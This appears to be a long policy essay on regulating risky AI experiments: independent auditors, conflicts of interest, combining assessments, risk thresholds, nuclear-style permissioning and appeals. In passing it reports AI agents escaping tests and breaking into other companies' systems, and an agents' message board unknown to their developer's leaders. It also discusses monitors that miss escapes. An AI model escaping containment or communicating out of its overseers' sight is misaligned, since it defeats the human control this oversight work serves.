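If hiding a problem is worth $50 million to a developer, a check finds it 80% of the time and the penalty is $100 million, the regulator has to check more than 62.5% of cases to deter the developer from hiding it. With a penalty of $500 million, checking just over 12.5% is enough. Rewarding an internal auditor for reporting the problem would further reduce the number of checks needed, because the developer would have to offer the auditor a bribe at least as large as the reward.

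In the model, a promotion or a rise in the value of the internal auditor's shares would have the same effect as a cash bribe. The assumption that the external auditor can't collude is less realistic. An outside firm that depends on the developer for its next contract or its access is closer to the model's internal auditor. The assumption would be more realistic if the regulator assigned the auditor and the auditor's fee came from a pool.

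Kofman and Lawarrée also assume deliberate collusion when they argue for using both auditors. OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so they weren't bribing anyone to keep quiet about it. A random external check can also find an honest oversight, but heavier fines won't prevent one if nobody realises that anything is wrong.

### AB 1's embedded evaluators

California's AB 1 would take the choice of embedded evaluator away from the largest developers and give it to the state. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, told Newsweek that it would have models "independently evaluated at every step—from development to deployment".

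Assignment by the state alone fixes only one of the main defects that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't give the evaluators' terms of payment, access or reporting, or the rules on conflicts of interest. If each developer negotiated the fee with its assigned evaluator and paid it directly, the developer could still reward leniency. Evaluators would be more independent if developers paid a fixed charge to the state and the state paid the evaluators.

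Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. They would start with how a developer monitors its agents, what permissions it gives them, and whether its models behave as intended. Apollo Research, which carries out embedded evaluations itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

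AB 1 could help with that last problem, because the state office would have emergency powers to act on what an evaluator found. A quarterly report would be far too slow for this, so an evaluator who sees agents leaving their environment should be able to call the office at once, without asking the developer's lawyers first. If the law also let the state remove an evaluator, it should require written reasons and a hearing, so that an official couldn't quietly replace someone whose reports were inconvenient.

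### Examiners inside banks

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has for years stationed examiners inside the largest ones. The examiners work for the government, but the banks fund the agency through fees. A bank can't pick its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes a report.

Even so, banks could once choose among several federal supervisors by changing their type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Congress abolished the thrift office after the financial crisis. An AI developer could avoid a strict auditor in much the same way if it could choose between state and federal auditors, or move a test to a more lenient state.

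Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss important things. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades run from London, while dozens of federal examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had given the OCC incomplete information, and that the agency had failed to follow up on repeated breaches of risk limits. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could likewise work there every day and never hear about a test in another department. Evaluators need a complete list of running experiments and the right to attend any of them.

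Examiners may also grow close to the firms they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff feared speaking up and deferred too much to banks. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling whose account was right. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* made public her secret recordings of meetings in which colleagues discussed how hard to press the bank.

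The pressure on an embedded evaluator is partly social. An evaluator who relies on the same small group of people every day for documents, explanations and a desk will find it unpleasant to accuse them of hiding something. It helps to have someone else judge the evidence. The evaluator could send findings to a reviewer at the regulator who has no office at the developer, and the reviewer could record every change to the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator should also be able to attach a dissent that supervisors can't edit.

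Federal law bars some senior bank examiners from taking a job with a bank they examined for one year after they leave the regulator. A year may be too short for auditors of AI companies, where a job could come with shares worth far more than an examiner's salary. A two-year bar would be a stronger deterrent, but the regulator would have to pay auditors well enough to accept it, or the best candidates would go to work for developers instead.

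### Shared funders, former colleagues and friends

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still have reasons to please it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links among AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Some wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a charity that funds AI safety.

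The map shows that these ties exist, but not that they changed any evaluator's findings. METR has strong links to this community and still said publicly that Anthropic's evidence didn't support one of the company's main safety conclusions. But an audit also has to persuade people who don't know the auditors personally. Under its conflict policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of every possible conflict. This is a good test, but people outside METR should also apply it to METR.

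The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, asks for more disclosure than most of the industry provides, but it has gaps. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 2025 and says that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives several examples of what the standard's checklist can miss:

- It asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, carried out before the company's planned share offering, was discussing a job there. The checklist answer was still "No".
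- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. His recent job didn't appear in the report's checklist.
- AEF-1 rules out financial control by the developer under evaluation, but doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which later became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the standard would require disclosure if Anthropic still holds its stake.

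Medical research has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology count ties to makers of competing products as relevant. Guideline panel members with such ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

The cardiologists' rule would suit AI audits, because banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the people able to do the work. A former OpenAI engineer could explain to the team how OpenAI's monitoring works, but shouldn't sign the opinion on it for four years. Anyone who starts job talks with a developer should tell the regulator the same day and leave the audit. The rule should also cover close relatives and partners, since Bak-Coleman rightly objects to a standard whose checklist wouldn't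 flag an evaluator who assessed a sibling's company.

Friendship is harder to regulate because AI safety researchers often studied together, share houses or attend the same small conferences, and nobody can list all the friendships among them. The regulator could ask each auditor direct questions, such as whether any close friend worked on the experiment. It could also put at least one person from outside the field on each audit team, perhaps an accident investigator or a financial auditor. An outsider would miss some technical problems but might be quicker to ask why everyone else trusts the same monitor.

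Paying auditors from a compulsory pool would also make them less dependent on donors. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for allowing evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An auditor seeking work in an approval system should disclose its large donors and their major AI holdings to the regulator, even if it publishes only a summary.

### Consulting, rotation and oversight after Enron

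Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An auditor who stated reservations about the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's practices. Enron complained, and Andersen then removed him from its work on the company.

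Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It gave a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, the power to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. It also barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and running the internal audit. The partners in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

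A consulting ban for AI auditors would need to cover services that accountants never sold. A firm might design a developer's monitor, sell it software for reading transcripts, or help train its next model. If the firm then audited an experiment that relied on any of these, it would be reviewing its own work. AB 1405 already forbids this, but a total ban on other business would be safer, because a large contract for unrelated software could also make an auditor reluctant to offend the developer. Several evaluators sell tools to developers to support their research, and they would have to give up either those sales or full-approval audits. A pool that paid properly would make it easier to choose the audits.

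Rotating auditors limits how close they get to a company, but it also loses what they have learned about it. Accountants sometimes miss problems in their first year with a client because they don't yet understand the business, and an AI company is at least as hard to understand. The European Union's rules for medical devices generally limit a lead auditor to three years in a row with one manufacturer. South Korea introduced a system in which listed companies choose their own auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses one for the next three.

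For an AI developer, a team of six auditors could serve three-year terms, with two leaving each year. The team would always include someone who remembered the last incident and someone who hadn't yet become friends with the developer's staff. The regulator should also rotate audit organisations, but less often while so few exist. If two firms swapped clients every three years, each would know that the other would soon read its old files, which would encourage careful audits unless the firms agreed to go easy on each other.

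Sarbanes-Oxley also ended a system in which auditors mostly regulated themselves. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can fine audit firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. In each inspection, it selects some of the firm's past audits and reads the working papers.

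Even this system was vulnerable to the firms it inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former staff of the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some partners then went back over their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. A regulator that plans surprise re-checks of AI audits should therefore choose them at the last moment and tell very few people. It should also restrict its staff from joining auditors they have inspected.

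### Making auditors liable

Regulators can act only on the bad audits they discover. People harmed by a bad audit can sometimes sue the auditor, as women with defective breast implants did in Europe.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical material it had declared. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received them. PIP went bankrupt, and a court later convicted its founder of fraud. Many patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system. PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, as European law allowed.

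TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory several times over about a decade, with advance notice. It hadn't tested the implants or compared PIP's purchases of silicone with its production, a check that might have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland answered that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to review the manufacturer's quality system rather than to test the product.

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to each country's law whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In France, after conflicting judgments, a Paris appeal court held in 2021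 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A certifier's liability for the same work could therefore depend on where a patient sued.

An approval law should define the auditor's duties more precisely. For an AI experiment, they might include recounting the raw results behind each main claim, visiting without notice, and following up any sign that records are missing. An auditor that signed without checking should have to pay for the damage, but not one that carried out all these duties and still missed a skilful fraud. European law has since moved in this direction for medical devices, requiring at least one unannounced audit of a manufacturer every five years, though AI auditors would need to visit much more often.

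Unlimited liability for auditors would probably do more harm than good. A serious AI accident could cost billions of dollars, while even a busy audit organisation might have only a few million. If anyone could sue it for the full loss, a careful nonprofit might refuse to audit the most dangerous experiments, leaving them to a shell company with few assets. Bankruptcy would limit what victims received from either one.

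A workable rule would limit an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence to several times the audit fee, say $10 million on a $1 million audit, and require the auditor to carry insurance for that amount. The limit wouldn't apply to deliberate falsification or reckless disregard of evidence. The developer would remain liable for its experiment and couldn't recover its own losses from an auditor it had deceived. Auditors also need protection from developers' lawsuits. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits over reasonable methods and unflattering conclusions, because legal costs alone could ruin a small organisation even if its audit was right.

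## Combining the assessments into a decision

The regulator has two assessments of the same experiment, and they may conflict. It could refuse approval if either assessor objects, refuse only if both object, or investigate any objection further and then decide for itself.

### Comparing the rules

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose one application in 100 is for a dangerous experiment. The developer's internal assessors catch 70% of dangerous experiments and object to 5% of safe ones. The external auditor catches 80% of dangerous experiments and objects to 10% of safe ones. For now, assume their errors are independent, so the auditor is no more likely to miss a dangerous experiment that the developer missed.

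If the regulator refuses every experiment that either assessor objects to, it approves a dangerous experiment only when both assessors miss the danger, which happens 30% × 20% = 6% of the time. Both assessors clear a safe experiment 95% × 90% = 85.5% of the time, so the regulator refuses 14.5% of safe experiments.

If the regulator refuses an experiment only when both the developer and the auditor object, it refuses just 5% × 10% = 0.5% of safe experiments. But both catch a danger only 70% × 80% = 56% of the time, so 44% of dangerous experiments go ahead. If the regulator relied on the developer's assessment alone, only 30% would.

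The regulator could also decide the disputed cases itself. In 10,000 applications, the assessors would disagree about 1,424, of which only 38 would be for dangerous experiments. Suppose the regulator's staff catch three-quarters of those 38 and wrongly refuse a tenth of the 1,386 safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous experiments approved, out of 100 | Safe experiments refused, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
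| Refuse if either assessor objects | 6 | 1,436 |
| Refuse only if both object | 44 | 50 |
| Regulator decides when they disagree | 16 | 188 |

If the regulator decides each case itself instead of refusing whenever an assessor objects, it approves roughly 130 more safe experiments for each extra dangerous one. That is probably a good trade if the danger is some stolen credentials, but a terrible one if it is thousands of deaths. At the full-approval level, an unresolved objection from either assessor should therefore block the experiment. With 15 such applications a year, this would delay about two safe experiments, and the developer could usually fix the problem and reapply. For less dangerous experiments, the regulator can weigh the reasons for an objection.

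The regulator should read the assessors' reasons in every case, because a count of objections doesn't show how serious the problems are. An auditor might object to a missing log that the developer can supply in an afternoon. It is more worrying if two assessors both clear an experiment but each admit that they couldn't test the filter. If the regulator still can't tell whether the risk is low enough, Belfield says it should refuse approval, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

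### When both assessors miss the same danger

Out of 10,000 applications in the example, both assessors would clear 6 dangerous experiments and about 8,465 safe ones. An experiment that both clear therefore has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 before anyone examined it.

That figure depends on the assessors making different mistakes. If the auditor misses 60% of the dangers that the developer missed, instead of 20%, the number missed by both rises from 6 to 18 and the chance rises to about 1 in 470.

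The auditor's record might not reveal this overlap. The auditor could miss 18 of the 30 dangerous experiments that the developer missed and only 2 of the 70 that the developer caught, and still catch 80% of the 100. To detect the overlap, the regulator could give the developer's risk team and the auditor the same practice case with planted flaws, then compare which flaws each missed.

Assessors may share blind spots because they trained in the same laboratories, use the same published tests, or rely on the same AI model to read transcripts. The order in which the auditor reads the material is another cause, and the easiest to fix. An auditor who sees the developer's estimate of 1 in 50 before examining a filter will tend to start from that number and look for reasons to adjust it.

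Auditors should record their own assessment before reading the developer's. The developer would give the auditor a description of the experiment, the raw records and access to the systems. The auditor would then list the hazards, with rough estimates, and file the list with the regulator before opening the developer's assessment. It could revise its estimates afterwards, but it would have to explain why. If the auditor changed an estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 45 after reading the developer's estimate of 1 in 50, the regulator could ask what evidence led to the change. An embedded evaluator has probably heard the developer's view already, so a colleague from outside the company should write the initial list.

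To similar effect, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating ones the company has chosen. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, also collects opinions separately for its most contentious decisions. Under its *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), the official in charge asks senior colleagues for written views on a proposed decision, normally within five working days. To avoid "group-think", they may not confer until all have replied.

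These precautions won't help with a danger that nobody in the field knows about.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Two assessors can also work separately, agree that a risk is tiny, and both be relying on an argument with a hole in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument is sound*. They write the full risk as

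*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*),

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. The safety report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument. The regulator also needs the chance that the argument has a serious flaw and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds 1% × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million, so the full risk is about 11 in a million. If the developer refined its calculation until it reached 1 in a billion, the full risk would still be about 10 in a million.

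A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues look for errors in the underlying theory, the model of the particular case, and the calculations. In 1954, American scientists who understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because their model left out the reaction of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

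An error in a risk argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than stated. But when the stated risk is close to zero, the true risk can hardly be lower, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. AI experiments do have a plausible mechanism, since agents have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems.

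The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is usually little more than a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers can't avoid using experts' imprecise, contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. A regulator may not know whether the right figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, but it can still see that a claim of 1 in a billion is worth very little without an account of how the argument behind it could fail.

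The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. In the example, the full risk falls from about 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. A developer might argue that its agents can't leave the test environment and, separately, that the model is too weak to do serious damage if they did. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team argue that there is a danger while a "blue" team makes a neutral assessment.

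The correction matters less when the stated risk is high. In the sample test of 200 bug-fixing agents, the developer claimed a risk of 1 in 500. Allowing for a 1 in 10 chance that the assessment is flawed, and a 1 in 20 risk if it is, raises this to about 1 in 150. The risk would still be under the developer's 1 in 100 threshold, but with much less room for error.

### The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

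Physicists faced an extreme form of this problem at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before its Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared the collisions would create microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything around them into more of the same.

CERN's management asked a panel of independent experts to examine the danger, and in 2003 the panel reported that it had found no basis for any conceivable threat. The management then commissioned five physicists to update the work. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists four of them at CERN's own theory division and the fifth at a research institute in Moscow. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise its governing council, reviewed and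 endorsed the report.

Their main argument was that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, and have done so often enough to equal about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme. Ellis and colleagues discussed a weakness in this comparison. Anything a cosmic ray creates on Earth flies off at high speed, while a black hole from the collider might move slowly enough to stay. They answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, and that these stars still exist.

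The legal scholar Eric Johnson criticises the process in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the detailed black hole study the group relied on. Otto Rössler, a German chemist who believed the collider was dangerous, sent his papers to two major journals. Both rejected them, and CERN's scientists never formally responded. Rössler may well have been wrong, but a formal reply would have let outsiders see why. Opponents went to court in several countries, but no court stopped the collider.

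Ord and colleagues admired the black hole study because it offered several arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. They still thought the safety report shouldn't settle the question. Suppose the world would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the report was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for such a low figure. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

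The worry has a precedent in an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if the planet had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

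The Large Hadron Collider has run since then without causing a disaster. Both CERN and most of its careful critics would have predicted this, so it doesn't settle whether the review was good enough. CERN wanted the experiment, chose the reviewers and decided to proceed, without needing permission from an outside regulator. AI developers also lack the kind of evidence that helped CERN most, which was that similar collisions had happened in nature for billions of years without causing a disaster, because AI agents don't occur in nature.

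### British nuclear permissioning

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses a procedure called "permissioning" that is much closer to the one an AI approval system would need. Under the conditions attached to every licence, it covers new construction, modifications to existing plants and experiments on them. ONR also oversees a small number of powerful companies. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* lists nine operating reactors and three companies holding the site licences.

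Suppose an operator wants to run an unusual test on a reactor.

1. The operator writes a safety case for the test and proposes a safety category for it. ONR concentrates on the highest category and lets operators handle most of the lowest themselves.
2. Other people inside the company review the case. In ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), an independent reviewer is someone with no stake in the activity, no direct management responsibility for it, and no earlier part in developing the idea. These reviewers need a route to the top of the company and the authority to advise that work should stop.
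3. For the most significant proposals, the operator consults its nuclear safety committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operation. At least five must attend each meeting, one of them independent.
4. The operator sends the case to ONR after its own final committee has sanctioned it. ONR's specialists examine selected parts, and may inspect the site.
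5. ONR writes a report justifying its decision and, if satisfied, issues the permission. Another inspector checks the document before it goes out.

The safety committee only advises, and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains that requiring it to approve proposals could undermine that role. But the operator must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR why. Members who work or consult for the operator don't count as independent, and ONR can veto any appointment. An AI developer's safety committee could work under the same rules, which would give the regulator information about internal disputes that OpenAI's outside critics never had.

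ONR's inspectors talk to the operator early about the hazards and the evidence they expect. They may accept an advance copy of the case, but they give no formal feedback on it, because feedback might lead the operator's reviewers to defer to the regulator instead of finding problems themselves. An AI regulator should do the same, even when a developer is in a hurry.

Inspectors also watch for operators that split a project into several small proposals, each in a lower category than the whole project would be. ONR may require permission for construction before any radioactive material arrives, because early choices can rule out safer designs. For a new reactor, ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) places the first major hold point at the pouring of nuclear concrete, with others before commissioning and operation. The equivalent for AI would be for the regulator to examine a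 test environment before the developer has spent months building around it.

#### Complaints about the British system

The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by the government-commissioned Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, found the wider system slow, costly and too cautious. Projects often generate tens of thousands of pages of documents. Operators over-engineer their plans to avoid arguments with regulators, and both sides hand much of the work to consultants, who have little reason to keep the documents short. One operator told the taskforce that it had avoided a cheaper way of building because the regulator wouldn't have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked about it.

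The taskforce also describes a decommissioning project at Winfrith, in Dorset, where a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos. The 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million and didn't change how anyone did the work.

Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new nuclear plant in Suffolk, disagrees with the general diagnosis. In its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), the group says regulation is generally proportionate already and that attacks on it undermine public confidence. But the government is adopting all the taskforce's recommendations, including a single lead regulator for each project, and expects to finish by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

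Much of the criticism of UK nuclear regulation concerns overlapping regulators and planning law, problems an AI approval system could avoid by letting one agency decide. The growing size of safety cases is a more serious warning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation typically tells operators to allow three months for permission, which is a long time in AI development. An AI regulator should limit the length of the main argument and request supporting records only where it intends to check them.

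### Setting the risk threshold

A regulator needs to decide how much risk is too much before it sees an application, or it may adjust its standards to suit the applicant. Other industries have set numerical limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

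Regulators agree less about disasters that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator therefore has no single accepted number to copy.

A threshold has to specify the harm, the period and the activities it covers. The sample test's limit of 1 in 100 was for an agent getting into an outside system, and would be far too high for a fatal accident. Small risks also add up, so if the government would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year from 15 full-approval experiments combined, each experiment could carry an average risk of only about 1 in 15,000. Applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to each experiment would allow a combined risk of about 1 in 67. American rocket regulators faced a similar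 choice, and replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds because they address harm directly and make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its risk was acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, and rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

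A regulator could derive a capability limit from the level of risk it will accept. It would choose that level, trace the steps by which an experiment could cause harm, and work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the accepted risk with the planned safeguards in place. It might conclude that a model able to break into a defended company network unaided must never run with a live internet connection. An auditor can test for that ability far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

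The regulator should refuse an experiment if either the developer or the auditor estimates that its risk is above the limit. An estimate below the limit should not guarantee approval, because the developer benefits from a low number and the argument behind it may be wrong. This rule keeps most of the strictness of a fixed limit while giving developers less reason to produce optimistic estimates.

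Developers have made little progress on setting their own risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they still mostly use capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining that level.

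Many companies also judge "marginal" risk, the amount their model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Marginal risk makes some sense for a released model that gives criminals slightly better advice than they could already find. But a model's escape from a test wouldn't happen at all without the experiment, so the regulator should consider the total risk instead.

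Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define these limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce would instead have the government set the national standard for tolerable nuclear risk. The same approach would suit AI, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. Ministers or legislators would set the limit openly, and the regulator would apply it to each case without consulting them.

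### Counting benefits and delay

Most experiments have some benefit, which is lost or delayed if a regulator refuses or postpones them. A regulator can allow for this by accepting more risk when the benefits are larger. Maritime regulators have done so by borrowing a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific advance may help many people without increasing anyone's revenue.

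The ALARP test is a more manageable way to count delay. Suppose waiting a month would let a developer install a monitor that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving is $500,000. If the delay costs $300,000, the developer should wait. It should probably wait even at $1 million, because that isn't grossly disproportionate to the saving, but not at $50 million.

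The taskforce wants to replace "grossly disproportionate" with a plain test of proportionality. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* describes this test as the same in substance as one the law firm had proposed. Under it, the $1 million delay might not be justified. For AI experiments, the stricter British tradition seems wiser for now, because estimates of the danger are poor and the people at risk often get none of the profit.

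The regulator should give delay more weight when it leaves people exposed to a danger. If a model is already in public use and an experiment could reveal how to stop it helping with cyberattacks, every week of waiting prolongs the risk to the public. If the experiment is a test before release, the company can postpone the release too, which loses it money but doesn't put the public in more danger. The regulator should ask which situation applies before it accepts that an experiment is urgent because it is safety research.

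Benefits, however large, shouldn't justify exceeding the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could request an exception for every experiment by promising a large benefit, such as a cure for cancer.

### Settling disagreements

When the developer and the auditor disagree, the regulator should first get them to name the exact claim in dispute. In the sample test, they disagreed about whether the monitor misses 10% or 40% of escapes. A third team could design and run 50 new escapes. Both sides should agree beforehand what result would change their minds. If no test can settle the point before the decision, the regulator should use the more pessimistic figure, provided there is evidence for it.

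The regulator's own staff may also disagree. ONR's *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (2022) sets out what happens when discussion fails. Anyone involved can submit a written statement of both views, the evidence for each and the consequences of rejecting either. A manager who was not previously involved in detail hears both sides and gives a written judgement. Anyone who still disagrees has three working days to appeal to a higher level, and the chief nuclear inspector makes the final decision. ONR postpones the disputed decision until the process ends.

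That postponement is the most useful part for AI. A specialist who thinks an experiment is too dangerous can delay it for a few days without first persuading a manager. To keep the delay from becoming an indefinite veto, the regulator should set a deadline for each stage, with perhaps ten working days in total.

### Conditions, reasons and appeals

A regulator with doubts will often prefer to approve an experiment with conditions. This works well when a condition addresses the doubt and somebody can check it. In the sample test, the regulator could approve 20 agents instead of 200, require the developer to replace the internet connection with stored copies of the 40 websites, and have the auditor confirm the disconnection before the test starts. A condition such as "the developer shall monitor the agents carefully" would achieve almost nothing, because nobody could tell whether the developer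 had broken it. If an experiment is acceptable only with a safeguard that doesn't yet exist, the regulator should refuse approval until the safeguard exists.

A refusal can also be limited to specific problems. In 2022, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation withheld a licence for the Sizewell C plant because of two outstanding matters. It later reassessed those matters without repeating the whole review, and granted the licence. An AI developer that fixes the one weak part of its application should get a similarly short second review.

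The regulator should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. European nuclear law, which ONR quotes in guidance on informing the public, requires governments to make necessary safety information available to workers and the public. For an AI experiment, a two-page notice could state the kind of test, the estimated risk and its range, the claims the auditor couldn't verify, any dissent and any conditions of approval. The regulator could withhold details that would help an attacker and publish them once the flaw they reveal is fixed. Publishing regularly would also let outsiders notice if one company kept getting easier terms than its rivals.

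A developer needs full written reasons for a decision in order to appeal it. Anthropic didn't get these from the Commerce Department in June 2026. In an approval system, a small panel outside the regulator could hear appeals, with members who understand AI, security and law. It could have a deadline of about 20 working days, and the experiment would wait in the meantime. The panel should consider only evidence that the regulator had when it decided. New evidence should go into a new application, because developers might otherwise save their best evidence for the appeal if they expected the panel to be more sympathetic.

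Approvals need an appeal route as well, because a developer will never challenge a decision in its own favour. The auditor and any employee who filed a written dissent could have three working days to ask the panel for a review before a full-approval experiment begins. Courts would still hear appeals over legal errors. A judge can't easily tell whether a monitor will catch an escaping agent, but can see whether the regulator ignored the auditor's objection or applied the wrong threshold.

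Developers might still be reluctant to appeal. The taskforce found that nuclear operators rarely challenge regulators because they fear delay and damage to their reputations. An AI regulator could make challenges more routine by letting a developer ask an official who hadn't worked on the case for a second opinion on a single condition within five days.

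## What goes wrong when the regulator relies on others' assessments

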